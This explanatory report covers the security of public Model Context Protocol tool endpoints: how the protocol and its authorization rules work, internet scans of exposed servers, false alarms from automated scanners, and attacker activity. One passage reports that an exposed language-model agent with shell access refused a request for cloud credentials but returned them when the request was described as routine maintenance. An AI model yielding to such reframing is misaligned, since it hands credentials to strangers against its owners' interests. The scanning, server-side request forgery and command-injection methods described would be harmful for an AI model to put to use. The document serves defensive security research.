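# Security of AI Agent Tool Endpoints on Public Web Services

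## How agent tool endpoints work and what changes when they are public

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Many web services now provide tool endpoints, which are fixed web addresses where an agent can send one request to list the available functions, called tools, and another to call one. A tool might look up an order, search some documents, or run a database query. Most tool endpoints follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) describes MCP as an agreed messaging pattern and transport format that AI systems use to manage interactions between services.

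The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread fast. When its maintainers announced the July 2026 version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure does not measure the number of running servers, because automated builds download the same library repeatedly. Many servers run on a programmer's own laptop, where only that programmer's software can reach them. Others are on the public internet, where anyone can send a request to a tool endpoint, with or without an AI model, just as they can to any other web address. The standard does not require a login, so what the sender gets back depends on checks that the operator has to add.

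### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant, and it contains the language model or a connection to one. Inside the host, each client handles traffic with one server, so a host that works with five servers runs five clients. The server is the program that offers the tools. It may run on the user's machine or on a company's remote machine.

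Servers can offer resources and prompts as well as tools. Resources are pieces of data that the host can read, such as a configuration file, and each has its own address. Prompts are ready-made instructions that a user can pick from a menu. Tools matter most for security because calling one makes the server run code, which may change or delete things.

All messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a simple text format in which one program names a function and another runs it. The first specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024) distinguishes requests, responses and notifications. A request carries a unique ID and the name of a method. A response repeats the ID and holds either a result or an error. A notification has no ID and gets no reply. The two main methods are `tools/list` and `tools/call`.

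Suppose a bookshop runs an MCP server at shop.example with a single tool, `look_up_order`. A customer has added the shop to a chat application and asks about order 1042.

Under the current version the client can start straight away. If it needs to learn the server's abilities first, it can send `server/discover`, a method that every server has to support, as the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) records. Next the client sends `tools/list`. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool takes. The host hands all this to the language model together with the customer's question. The model picks `look_up_order` and fills in the number, and the client sends this:

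```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: look_up_order

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "look_up_order",
   "arguments": {"order_number": "1042"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
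     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "ExampleChat", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The server queries the shop's database and replies:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
                "text": "Order 1042: shipped on 2 December"}]}}
```

The host passes the text to the model, and the model writes the customer an answer.

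A person with a command-line tool can send that same request without a language model and get the same reply. The request includes the client's name, ExampleChat, but any other program can send the same name. The server logs in to the database with the shop's password, so the database has no record of which customer or stranger caused the query.

Before July 2026, a client had to open with an `initialize` message, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to include in later requests. This handshake did not restrict who could connect. In the example published with the release candidate (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026), the opening message contains a protocol version, an empty list of capabilities and the client's own name for itself, none of which is secret.

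### From a local pipe to a web address

A transport is the channel that carries the messages. According to the Model Context Protocol's transport overview, messages have the same meaning on every transport, so a developer can move a server from one to another without changing the tools.

With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a child process on the same machine. It writes requests to the process's input and reads replies from its output, one message per line. Under the first transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2024), clients should support this method whenever possible.

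Those same rules defined a web transport with two addresses. The client opened a long-lived connection to the first, and the server sent messages over it as server-sent events, a standard web technique for streaming text. The first event contained the second address, where the client posted all its own messages. In March 2025 the maintainers replaced this design with Streamable HTTP, which needs one address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes the current version, in which that address accepts POST requests and the server answers each with a single JSON object or with a stream used only for that request. Versions between March 2025 and July 2026 also had sessions and a standing stream that a client could open with a GET request, but the July 2026 revision removed both.

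The maintainers have deprecated the two-address design, but operators who still want to support old clients should keep both old addresses running alongside the new one. They then have three addresses to guard, and a login check on one does not protect the other two.

Moving from stdio to HTTP removes a protection that developers may not have noticed. A stdio server runs as a child process with no network address, so only software already running on the same machine with the user's rights can send it messages. Such software can usually read the user's files and keys anyway, so a stdio server can do without a login. It takes its credentials from its environment, meaning settings that the user supplied when starting it. The Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026), updated on 16 November, includes a plan to carry HTTP messages over stdio for local servers while keeping the security guarantees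 of a subprocess.

An HTTP server, by contrast, listens on a port. If it listens only on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, other programs on that machine can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network interface, anyone whose traffic can reach the machine can connect. On a cloud host with no firewall, that means anyone on the internet. Listening on 0.0.0.0 therefore exposes the same tools, with the same powers, to more possible callers.

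The Streamable HTTP rules contain three precautions against this. Servers must check the Origin header, in which a browser reports the website that triggered a request. Servers on a user's own machine should listen only on 127.0.0.1, and all servers should authenticate all connections. In internet standards, "must" marks an absolute requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so only the first precaution is mandatory.

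The only firm requirement, checking the Origin header, addresses a narrow attack called DNS rebinding. A hostile website loads in the victim's browser, then changes its domain name's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, the victim's own computer. The browser then treats the victim's local server as part of the hostile site and lets the page send it requests. Those requests still carry the hostile name in the Origin header, so a server that checks the header can refuse them. The check does little to stop someone sending requests from a script, because the script can omit the header and the rule requires a server to refuse a request only when the header is present and invalid. The November 2024 rules already included all three precautions at the same strength, so for two years a public server with no login has violated a recommendation in the transport rules, but not a requirement.

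### Four questions about any endpoint

Whether a public endpoint is dangerous depends on who can reach it, which callers the server has identified, which tools each of those callers may use, and what the server's backend credentials allow.

Who can reach a tool endpoint depends on the network interface the server listens on, the firewall in front of it, and any proxy that forwards outside traffic to it. An operator who knows that all the callers work in one office can solve most of the security problem with these network controls.

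Identifying the caller is authentication. For the bookshop it might mean that each request carries a token, a string that the shop issued after the customer logged in. Deciding what an identified caller may do is authorization, a separate step that developers easily run together with the login. Web servers even have different refusals for the two. Status 401 means that the request lacks a valid token. Status 403 means that the server has understood who is calling and still refuses, for instance because the token does not cover the operation. (Confusingly, the official name of 401 is "Unauthorized", and servers also use 403 to reject a bad Origin header.)

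With server-level permissions, if the shop adds `issue_refund` and `export_customers` to `look_up_order`, one check opens all three tools, so a customer who may look up an order may also export the customer list. With tool-level permissions, the server checks each tool separately when a client lists it or calls it. A customer allowed to use `look_up_order` could still enter somebody else's order number. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, similarly notes that a shopping-cart number identifies a cart but is not evidence that the agent presenting it may use that cart, so the server has to check ownership on every call.

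Backend credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the server uses to access databases and other systems. Their permissions limit how much can go wrong. If the bookshop's server uses a database account that can only read the orders table, a stranger who gets past every other check can read only orders. If it uses the administrator's account, a single flaw in `look_up_order` may expose the entire database. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends a token that can access only what the tools need, with separate paths for reading and writing. Its public example is GitHub's setup for agent workflows, in which the MCP server is read-only, write operations go through a separate job with its own permissions, and a gateway keeps a list of the tools an agent can see.

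The answers have to be read together. An endpoint without a login that lets anyone search a company's published manuals hardly needs one if its account can see only those manuals. A server with a perfect login is still insecure if anyone can register and every registered user gets every tool. These problems are not specific to AI, and NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from May, treats authentication, authorization and input validation as still necessary around MCP. The sheet also warns that agentic systems bring new risks that established defences do not adequately address. Those include text that misleads the model, which is a danger even when no stranger can reach the endpoint.

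### Authorization in the specification, 2024 to 2026

Each version of the specification is named by its date. Version 2024-11-05 did not include authentication or authorization in the core specification. According to the specification, ways to add them were being considered, and in the meantime a client and a server could agree on their own scheme. The transport rules of the same date recommended authentication, but developers had no standard way to implement it.

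Version 2025-03-26 introduced the method. Its authorization page (Model Context Protocol, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.1, the latest draft of a standard that lets users grant an application limited access to their accounts through a token, without sharing a password. If a client had no token, a server that required authorization had to return status 401, and the client would then send the user to a login page. In the worked example, the MCP server issued the tokens itself, so anyone publishing a few tools also had to run a login system or use a third party's login and tie its tokens to their own.

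According to the changelog for version 2025-06-18 of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP server became an OAuth resource server, which checks tokens but leaves issuing them to an authorization server that may belong to somebody else. The new authorization page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a rule about a token's audience, the service it is meant for. A server must reject any token that was not issued for it and must not pass a client's token on to another service. If the bookshop's server needs to query a delivery company, it has to obtain a separate token from the delivery company's side. Otherwise the delivery company might accept the customer's token on the assumption that the shop had vetted it, which security engineers call a confused deputy problem. The rule keeps the caller's credentials separate from the backend credentials but does not limit how powerful the backend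 credentials are.

Version 2025-11-25 of MCP dealt mostly with how clients identify themselves and how much access they request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends that a client identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details, which suits clients and servers that have had no earlier contact. It also describes how a server that refuses a request can list the scopes the operation needs. A scope is a named limit on what a token may be used for, such as `files:read`. The client can then ask the user for one more scope when it needs it, instead of requesting everything at the start. The overview of the same revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and leaves access controls to those who build the software.

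Version 2026-07-28 is current as of December 2026. The maintainers had planned a successor for that month but now aim for 30 March 2027. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release. Besides dropping the handshake and sessions, version 2026-07-28 tightened OAuth in several places. When a reply names its issuer, a client that works with several authorization servers must now check that the name matches the server it meant to use, so that it does not send one server's login code to another. It must also keep each server's credentials separate. The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, an older way for clients to register automatically with an authorization server.

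The more useful change for tool-level permission is that every call now repeats the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` HTTP header, as in the bookshop request above. A gateway in front of the server can therefore allow or refuse calls by tool without reading the message body. However, the gateway might approve `look_up_order` from the header while the server runs `issue_refund` from the body, so servers must reject any request in which the two differ. Older protocol versions have no such rule, so a gateway that enforces policy on these headers should also check the version and refuse older requests.

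All these revisions say, in almost the same words, that authorization is optional. The rules for implementations that choose to support it are more exact. The table summarizes them for HTTP servers, based on Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers on stdio should not follow these rules and should take credentials from their environment instead.

| Matter | Status in version 2026-07-28 |
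|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Following the OAuth-based rules when using it over HTTP | Recommended |
| Server publishes where clients can obtain a token | Required |
| Client sends the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address | Required |
| Server checks that the token is valid and meant for this server | Required |
| Server answers an invalid or expired token with status 401 | Required |
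| Server accepts tokens meant for others, or passes tokens on | Forbidden |
| Client requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Server names the missing scopes when it refuses a call | Recommended |
| Which scope opens which tool | The operator's choice |

A server can meet every requirement in that table and still open all its tools to anyone with one broad token. The requirements secure how the server identifies callers. They also provide scopes for specifying which tools a caller may use, but operators can choose not to use them.

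The login also suits some callers poorly. In their November roadmap, the maintainers admit that MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser who can give consent. Increasingly, the caller is a program in a data centre acting for someone who is absent, and existing servers rely on long-lived tokens and API keys that users paste in. The maintainers list an identity scheme for agents among their priorities.

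### Annotations such as readOnlyHint

Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach annotations to each tool, which describe the tool but do not act as permissions. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed these annotations in a March 2026 blog post. Four of these annotations are yes-or-no hints about behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that does not modify anything, `destructiveHint` marks one whose changes may destroy data, `idempotentHint` marks one that a client can safely call twice with the same arguments, and `openWorldHint` marks one that deals with outside parties, such as a web search. By default, clients should treat a tool with no annotations as one that modifies data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

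Hosts mainly use tool annotations to decide when to interrupt the user. A chat application might run a read-only tool at once but show a confirmation box before running a destructive one. This use was controversial at first. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of MCP, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls all annotations hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

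That compromise protects an agent's user from a dishonest server. On a public endpoint, the danger is a dishonest caller attacking an honest server, and the annotations do not prevent that. The host displays the confirmation box, so a stranger who writes requests by hand, without a host, never sees it, and `destructiveHint` on `issue_refund` will not delay a refund. The stranger can even use the annotations in the tool list to find the tools worth calling.

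The hints do not bind the tool's code either. A programmer may mark a tool as read-only and later add a line that writes to a log table, or may have mislabelled the tool from the start. The maintainers say that annotations "aren't enforcement", and they distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. A contract belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. They add that a tool's risk can depend on which other tools the agent has. A tool that searches email is fairly low-risk until the same agent also has a tool that can send data out, and an annotation on one of them cannot express that.

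Setting `readOnlyHint` on the bookshop's `look_up_order` tool lets a chat application skip a confirmation dialog. If the tool uses a database account without write permission, it can't alter an order, regardless of its annotation or who calls it.

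## Internet scans of exposed tool endpoints

Researchers usually count publicly reachable tool endpoints in two steps. They first collect addresses that might host an MCP server, often from a search engine such as Shodan, FOFA or Censys, which continuously connects to public internet addresses and stores the replies. They then send each address an `initialize` message, the handshake that opened every MCP connection before July 2026, and keep the addresses that reply in the right format. Most then send `tools/list`. Few send `tools/call`, because calling a stranger's tool may change data, run up the owner's bills or return records the researcher has no right to see.

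The published counts run from a few hundred servers to more than 21,000. Most of that spread comes from differences in method.

### Counting servers that answer strangers

The security company Knostic published one of the first counts of exposed MCP servers in 2025. Its team wrote more than 100 Shodan searches for traces of MCP, such as fragments of protocol text, links to `/mcp` and the header of a Python web server common in MCP software. According to Knostic, a script then sent `initialize` to each candidate's root address and, if that failed, to other common paths. The script checked that the reply contained the request's ID and a description of the server. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg reports 1,862 servers. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all of these listed their tools without a login.

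That result is less striking because the script accepted only servers that completed a handshake without credentials. The sample therefore excluded servers that required a login on the first request. The hand check shows that servers completing the handshake without credentials also tend to list their tools without them, but it cannot show what share of all MCP servers lack a login.

Bitsight, a company that assesses cyber risk, published the next large count on 11 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Bitsight's scanner had records of hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test in a reasonable time. Cruz, in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, explains that the team tested only endpoints with "mcp" in the hostname or HTTP headers that suggested an MCP server, and tried `/mcp`,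 `/sse` and the root path on each. Roughly 1,000 servers returned their full tool list to an unknown client. The tools' names and descriptions suggested that they could run commands inside a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs packaged applications), read a company's customer accounts, send WhatsApp messages in bulk or execute shell commands.

Bitsight found fewer servers at the end of 2025 than Knostic had found earlier that year, although MCP was spreading quickly in that period. Comparing counts from two companies is weak evidence about growth. A repeat count by one company is better evidence if it used the same method. Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports that the company's count nearly tripled in a few months, to 1,467.

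Censys, which runs one of the search engines, then added MCP to its regular scanning and announced the new scanner in release notes dated 27 April (Censys, 2026). According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, collection began on 24 April. By 28 April the company had found 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses in 56 countries, and by 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services. At least part of this increase probably came from the scanner still completing its first passes over the internet, rather than from operators putting new servers online. Censys warned that both scanning progress and adoption would change the numbers quickly.

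Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Censys sorted these services by matching tool names against text patterns. It put 1,056 in a group for direct database access, and many of these advertised a tool that runs any SQL query the caller writes. Another 687 had tool names that suggested system control, a category covering shell access, command execution and process management. Tools with explicit names such as `run_command` or `shell_exec` appeared on only about 90 servers. Censys did not call any of the tools, and it notes that one named `shell_exec` may not execute anything.

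In June 2026 the incident response team at GuidePoint Security made a smaller count in less than a day, using scanning code written by an AI model. The team's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a search for one Python web server, uvicorn, that returned just over 8,400 hosts. The team probed nearly 62,000 addresses on those hosts and found 2,305 open MCP servers, or 2,045 after removing a block of duplicates.

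### Servers with a login, and tools that researchers called

None of those five companies counted the servers that refused them access, so none could say how common missing logins are. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, from Fudan University and Central South University, counted them in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They took candidates from FOFA and Shodan and removed duplicates by IP address and port, which left 28,715. A handshake script confirmed 7,973 of these as live MCP servers. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of the confirmed servers and found one that was not an MCP server.

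Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) wanted a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. (The team went on to test 119 of the OAuth servers for flaws in the login itself.)

The 40.55% share of open servers may be somewhat too high or too low. The script kept a candidate only if it returned a valid JSON-RPC reply with MCP features, so it would have missed servers behind gateways that reject unauthenticated requests with an ordinary web error page. Missing these servers raises the apparent share of open ones. A smaller error lowered it. When Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 1,118 servers they had classed as using OAuth, they found that 32 needed no login.

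In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested what the tools do. Padilla drew candidate servers from eleven sources, including software package registries, MCP directories, scanning engines and the public logs of newly issued web certificates. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, a total of 640 after removing duplicates. Padilla tested 414 of them with Corvus, a purpose-built program that analyses what a server declares about itself and sends trial inputs to its tools, looking for signs that an input has reached a database or a command line. After manual checks, Padilla filed 68 security advisories, of which 19 were public when the paper appeared.

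In this study, 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used fixed tokens or API keys. Only the third run includes a count of servers whose tools anyone could call without credentials, which was 106 of 464, or about 23%. The share that was open in practice must have been higher, because some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess.

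The second is a count of 687 shell-execution tools across the 640 servers, all without access controls. Censys had earlier reported exactly 687 system-control services among 12,520, and Padilla cites Censys data elsewhere in the paper. The match could be a coincidence, but the count also averages more than one open shell tool per server, which is hard to reconcile with the third run, where fewer than a quarter of the servers were open. The count is not a sound basis for estimates until someone reproduces it.

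Padilla's most unusual result is how briefly servers last. Of the 464 confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, and only 25 new ones had appeared. Padilla attributes the disappearances to test builds, restarts on shared hosting platforms and laptops that go offline. Some of them may be measurement noise. In the previous three days, confirmed servers had more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%, so the scanning program was giving unsteady results. The servers that Padilla rated critical lasted longer than the rest. Nine of 41 disappeared, compared with the 17 expected at the overall rate.

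*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a summer 2026 report from the cloud security company Wiz, reports MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in Wiz's own data. About one in six of those environments, or roughly 13% of the total, had at least one internet-facing MCP server. Wiz's researchers also called tools on the exposed servers, avoiding any that might write or delete data. About 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive backend. Wiz does not say how many servers it examined.

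### Why the counts differ

The table sets the seven studies side by side.

| Study | Source of candidates | What it counted | Result | Called tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic, 2025 | Shodan | Servers that complete a handshake without a login | 1,862 | No |
| Cruz (Bitsight), December 2025 | Bitsight's scan data, narrowed by hostname and headers | Servers that list their tools without a login | About 1,000 | No |
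| Censys, April 2026 | Its own scanner | Services that complete a handshake without a login | 12,520 | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | FOFA and Shodan | Servers that reply in MCP format, with or without a login | 7,973, of which 3,233 open | Not in the census |
| GuidePoint Security, June 2026 | Modat, for one Python web server | Servers that complete a handshake without a login | 2,045 | No |
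| Padilla, July 2026 | Eleven sources | Servers that complete a handshake | 640 | Yes, in tests of 414 |
| Wiz, summer 2026 | Its data on cloud environments | Internet-facing servers in those environments | Percentages only | Yes, but none that write or delete |

Each scan can count only servers among the candidates it checks. GuidePoint's search could not find a server written in JavaScript, because uvicorn runs only Python. Cruz acknowledges that Bitsight could easily miss a server at an unusual path. Searching by numeric address alone can also miss servers, because one machine can host many websites and use the hostname in the request to select one. Censys needed the right hostname to reach 4,823 (38.5%) of its services.

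How a scan removes duplicates affects its server count just as much. Suppose the bookshop from the previous section runs its server on two machines, both reachable as shop.example, and leaves a test copy running on a second port of the first machine. Counting by hostname gives one server, counting by IP address gives two, and counting by IP address and port gives three. All three copies have the same tools, so a researcher who counts distinct tool sets finds one.

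Real data show the same effect on a larger scale. GuidePoint's list contained 260 servers named "news-extractor", 258 of them on one company's network. Removing all 260 leaves exactly the 2,045 servers that GuidePoint reports. Censys includes 262 services with the same name, probably the same cluster, in its total of 12,520. It also found one IP address with 177 services, and 5,336 services that share their exact set of tool names with at least one other. After removing duplicates by address and port, Zhou and colleagues still discarded as copies 387 of the 1,118 OAuth servers they examined more closely. Directories also contain duplicates. In an article for The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a researcher at OX Security reduced 15,465 listings in five MCP registries to 5,095 hostnames, of which 2.3% no longer led anywhere.

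Wiz found that 70% of servers list their tools without a login, while 42% allow calls without one. A well-built server may show its tools to everyone and still refuse calls from users who haven't logged in. That probably explains some of the difference between the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found and Padilla's 23%, since Padilla's figure concerns calls. Padilla also drew on registries of commercially run servers, whose operators have more reason to require a login.

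### Two answers about protocol versions

Censys and Wiz disagree about which version of MCP exposed servers run. Censys recorded version 2025-03-26 for 89.4% of its services and the original 2024-11-05 for 8.3%. Wiz reports that nearly all its servers negotiate 2024-11-05, and infers that they run software from before the standard had a login method. Version negotiation explains most of the disagreement, because a server replies with the version the client requests if it supports that version. A scanner that requests 2024-11-05 can therefore get that version from newer software too.

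Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) requires a server to answer a client's `initialize` message with the same protocol version the client named, if the server supports it. Otherwise, the server answers with another version, preferably the latest it supports. A server that supports every version up to 2025-11-25 will therefore report 2024-11-05 to a scanner that names that version and 2025-03-26 to a scanner that names that one.

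The scanner's programmer sets the requested version. Bitsight's published message requests 2024-11-05. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports that an unidentified scanner in a small web host's logs requested 2025-03-26. Censys and Wiz have not published their requests, but their results allow a partial test.

Censys's report calls 2025-03-26 the current protocol version, although two newer ones had appeared by then. Censys therefore probably requested 2025-03-26 in its scan, and the replies are consistent with that. Nine in ten servers returned that version, 8.3% returned the older one, as servers that did not support 2025-03-26 would, and 1.7% returned 2025-06-18 or 2025-11-25. If Censys had instead requested 2025-11-25, every server that supported it would have had to return it. Only 88 of the 12,520 servers did, which would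 mean that almost no operator had updated in five months.

A server that answers with 2025-03-26 must support that version, so the replies Censys received also help explain Wiz's results. If Wiz had requested 2025-03-26 or later from a similar group of servers, most would have answered with a version newer than 2024-11-05. Either Wiz requested the oldest version, or the servers it examined in company clouds are far more out of date than those on the internet at large. The first explanation is simpler, though only Wiz can confirm it. A scanner could settle such questions by sending each server two handshakes, one with the oldest version and one with the newest.

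Wiz partly attributes the missing logins to old software, but authorization is still optional in the current version of MCP. An operator who only updates the library will therefore still have an open server.

Future scans will also be more difficult because version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol dropped the handshake. Under the maintainers' specification, each request now declares its own version, and the server accepts or rejects each one separately. The scans with published methods all relied on the `initialize` handshake, so the same methods will not detect a server that supports only the new version. A fall in the counts at the end of 2026 might therefore only reflect upgrades.

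### How many of these servers are dangerous

Arguably, most servers that allow anonymous access are not security risks. Some operators want strangers to use their servers. Cruz found several that let AI applications search a product's public documentation, and Wiz says that anonymous access isn't automatically a risk. A login would protect very little on the 388 services in Censys's data that handle news, or on another 411 that deal mostly in read-only market data such as share prices.

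Others are decoys that security researchers set up to record attacks. Cruz found more than 1,100 addresses that imitated the start of an MCP connection, slightly more than the number of open servers in the final count. Those the team sampled all returned the same session ID and had hundreds of open ports. The imitations failed the full handshake, so Bitsight could exclude them, but a more careful decoy would pass. Censys describes one such server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server" and found on 18 hosts, which advertised a production database configuration and what looked like API keys. None of the data appeared to be genuine.

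Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. A server's tool list seldom shows whether it is one of these. For example, DBHub, a program that connects agents to databases, has a demonstration mode with an invented table of employees and salaries, which Cruz used to show how MCP works. Censys found 52 servers named after DBHub, but listing their tools does not show whether a given server holds the invented salaries or a company's payroll. If Padilla's churn figure is roughly right, many servers are also short-lived, which limits the harm.

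In the same random selection, however, Zhou and colleagues found a server connected to a company's customer relationship management system, which stores its customer records and sales history. The company had meant the server for internal use and had never added a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The team reported the flaw, which received the number CVE-2025-61510 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They do not state how many open servers they examined, so this finding can't be used to estimate how common such exposures are.

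Wiz found more such cases, some at Fortune 500 companies. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases and hardcoded credentials. A third exposed the results of an organization's security testing, including the file and line of each weakness. On a data analysis platform, an anonymous caller could list every connected database and run any query. In all these cases, the server used its own backend credentials to give anonymous callers access to the data.

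A few servers offered, as a single tool, a language-model agent with shell access to the machine, and only the model's judgement limited what a caller could do. One such agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but returned them when Wiz's researchers described the same action as routine maintenance. The credentials came from the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a machine can fetch temporary keys for its own cloud account. Wiz confirmed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to internal addresses, on a small number of hosts.

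Most open servers probably contain little worth stealing, and a minority give access to data that their owners would never knowingly publish. Multiplying Wiz's 10% by Censys's 12,520 would not give a reliable count of sensitive backends, because Wiz studied servers in company clouds, while Censys also counted hobby projects, decoys and news feeds, and the two defined an exposed server differently.

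Even a small minority is a serious problem because it is easy to find. GuidePoint's team needed less than a day to search, and every MCP server describes its tools in the same format, so one program can sort thousands of them. Few thefts have been reported, but that is weak evidence that few have happened. According to Wiz, a malicious call sets off no alert because it produces no failed login or unusual backend request.

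### False alarms from automated scanners

Many of the larger claims about MCP security come from automated scanners. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) checked how reliable these scanners are. They built MCPZoo, a collection of 113,927 MCP servers (64,611 of them unique), by having AI agents take published source code, install it and repair it until it ran. More than 37,000 of the servers worked well enough to be tested while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

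Half or more of the servers could still have a flaw, because one server can trigger several alerts. If a server triggers three, and each has an independent 50% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Alerts on the same server are rarely independent, though, since one misread line of code can set off all three. The result does mean that "96.89% risky" can be used only as a measure of the scanners' sensitivity.

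In *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro researchers Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 public code repositories of MCP servers. They found that 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable, a much lower rate than MCPZoo's. A flaw in source code may be unreachable in practice or sit behind a login that the operator adds later, so the two figures measure different things, but both are reasons to distrust raw alert counts.

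The census figures in this section are much less affected. Researchers can directly observe whether a server lists its tools without a login, and Zhou and colleagues found only one mistaken identification in 100. Findings are less certain when a program infers a flaw from indirect signs. Outside the authentication category, Corvus's modules flagged servers 275 times (some servers more than once), while Padilla's manual review led to 68 advisories. These two numbers don't give a false-alarm rate, because only high-confidence findings went to review. Padilla says the program's accuracy still has to be measured against known cases.

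One of the published advisories, on a document-processing server called epwforge, relied on indirect evidence. The server had a tool that fetched any web address a caller supplied. When Padilla pointed it at the cloud metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. Padilla took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the service and that its cloud credentials were accessible. But a firewall that silently discards a connection also causes a long delay, because the connection hangs until it times out. The missing address check was a real flaw, and a fix now restricts the tool to approved sites. Padilla did not retrieve the reply, for ethical reasons, so it remains unproven whether anyone could have obtained credentials through the flaw.

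## What web logs and decoy servers show about attackers

Web servers normally log every request, including requests for pages that don't exist, so an operator can check whether strangers are looking for tool endpoints. Santander Pelaez, a handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, checked 14 days of logs from one small web host. The host served a WordPress site, a couple of custom applications and a static devotional site. It had no MCP server, language model or coding assistant.

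Most of the scanning was routine. Bots flooded a WordPress interface, searched for `.env` files, where programmers keep passwords and keys, and requested the diagnostic pages of Spring Boot, a Java framework, hundreds of times. Only about 200 requests, or 14 a day, involved AI. Some sent a well-formed `initialize` message to `/mcp`. Others asked for the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor, or for the model lists of self-hosted language models. To look for an assistant's stored credentials, the bots used HEAD requests, which check whether a file exists without downloading it. Santander Pelaez thinks this suggests a very wide scan by people who expect to find nothing on most hosts.

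The MCP handshakes came from 49 IP addresses, more than any other category of scanning in the logs. Santander Pelaez concludes that this was a broad, distributed scan rather than the work of one researcher. The address count is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one operator can rent 49 machines and Santander Pelaez does not identify who owns the addresses. Some may have belonged to researchers. Censys had been sending handshakes across the internet since April, probably with the same protocol version as the handshake he published.

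Since the host had nothing at `/mcp`, the logs show only the first step. To see the next one, somebody has to answer.

### Decoys from November 2025 to July 2026

Researchers study attackers with honeypots, decoy servers that have no legitimate users. In early November 2025 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported on three decoy MCP servers. One was open, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. Strangers found each server within days but sent only the web and SSH probes that every internet-facing machine receives. GreyNoise saw no attack written for MCP. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a blog post published that week by mbgsec, noted that the test left out servers whose code is public on GitHub.

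The quiet had ended by the week of 3 January 2026, when GreyNoise researchers were tracking a campaign of command injection against MCP servers, according to OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026). In command injection, an attacker hides an operating-system command in input that a program passes on without checking.

Pillar Security, a security company, was running decoys at the same time. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) count 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems in December and January. By late January, reconnaissance of MCP endpoints made up 60% of the traffic. Cohen and Fogel attribute this reconnaissance to a single group and recommend blocking the addresses of one network, so the 60% may reflect how active that group was rather than how many attackers were targeting MCP. They also believe the group was preparing to move deeper into company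 networks, but reconnaissance alone isn't enough to establish that intent.
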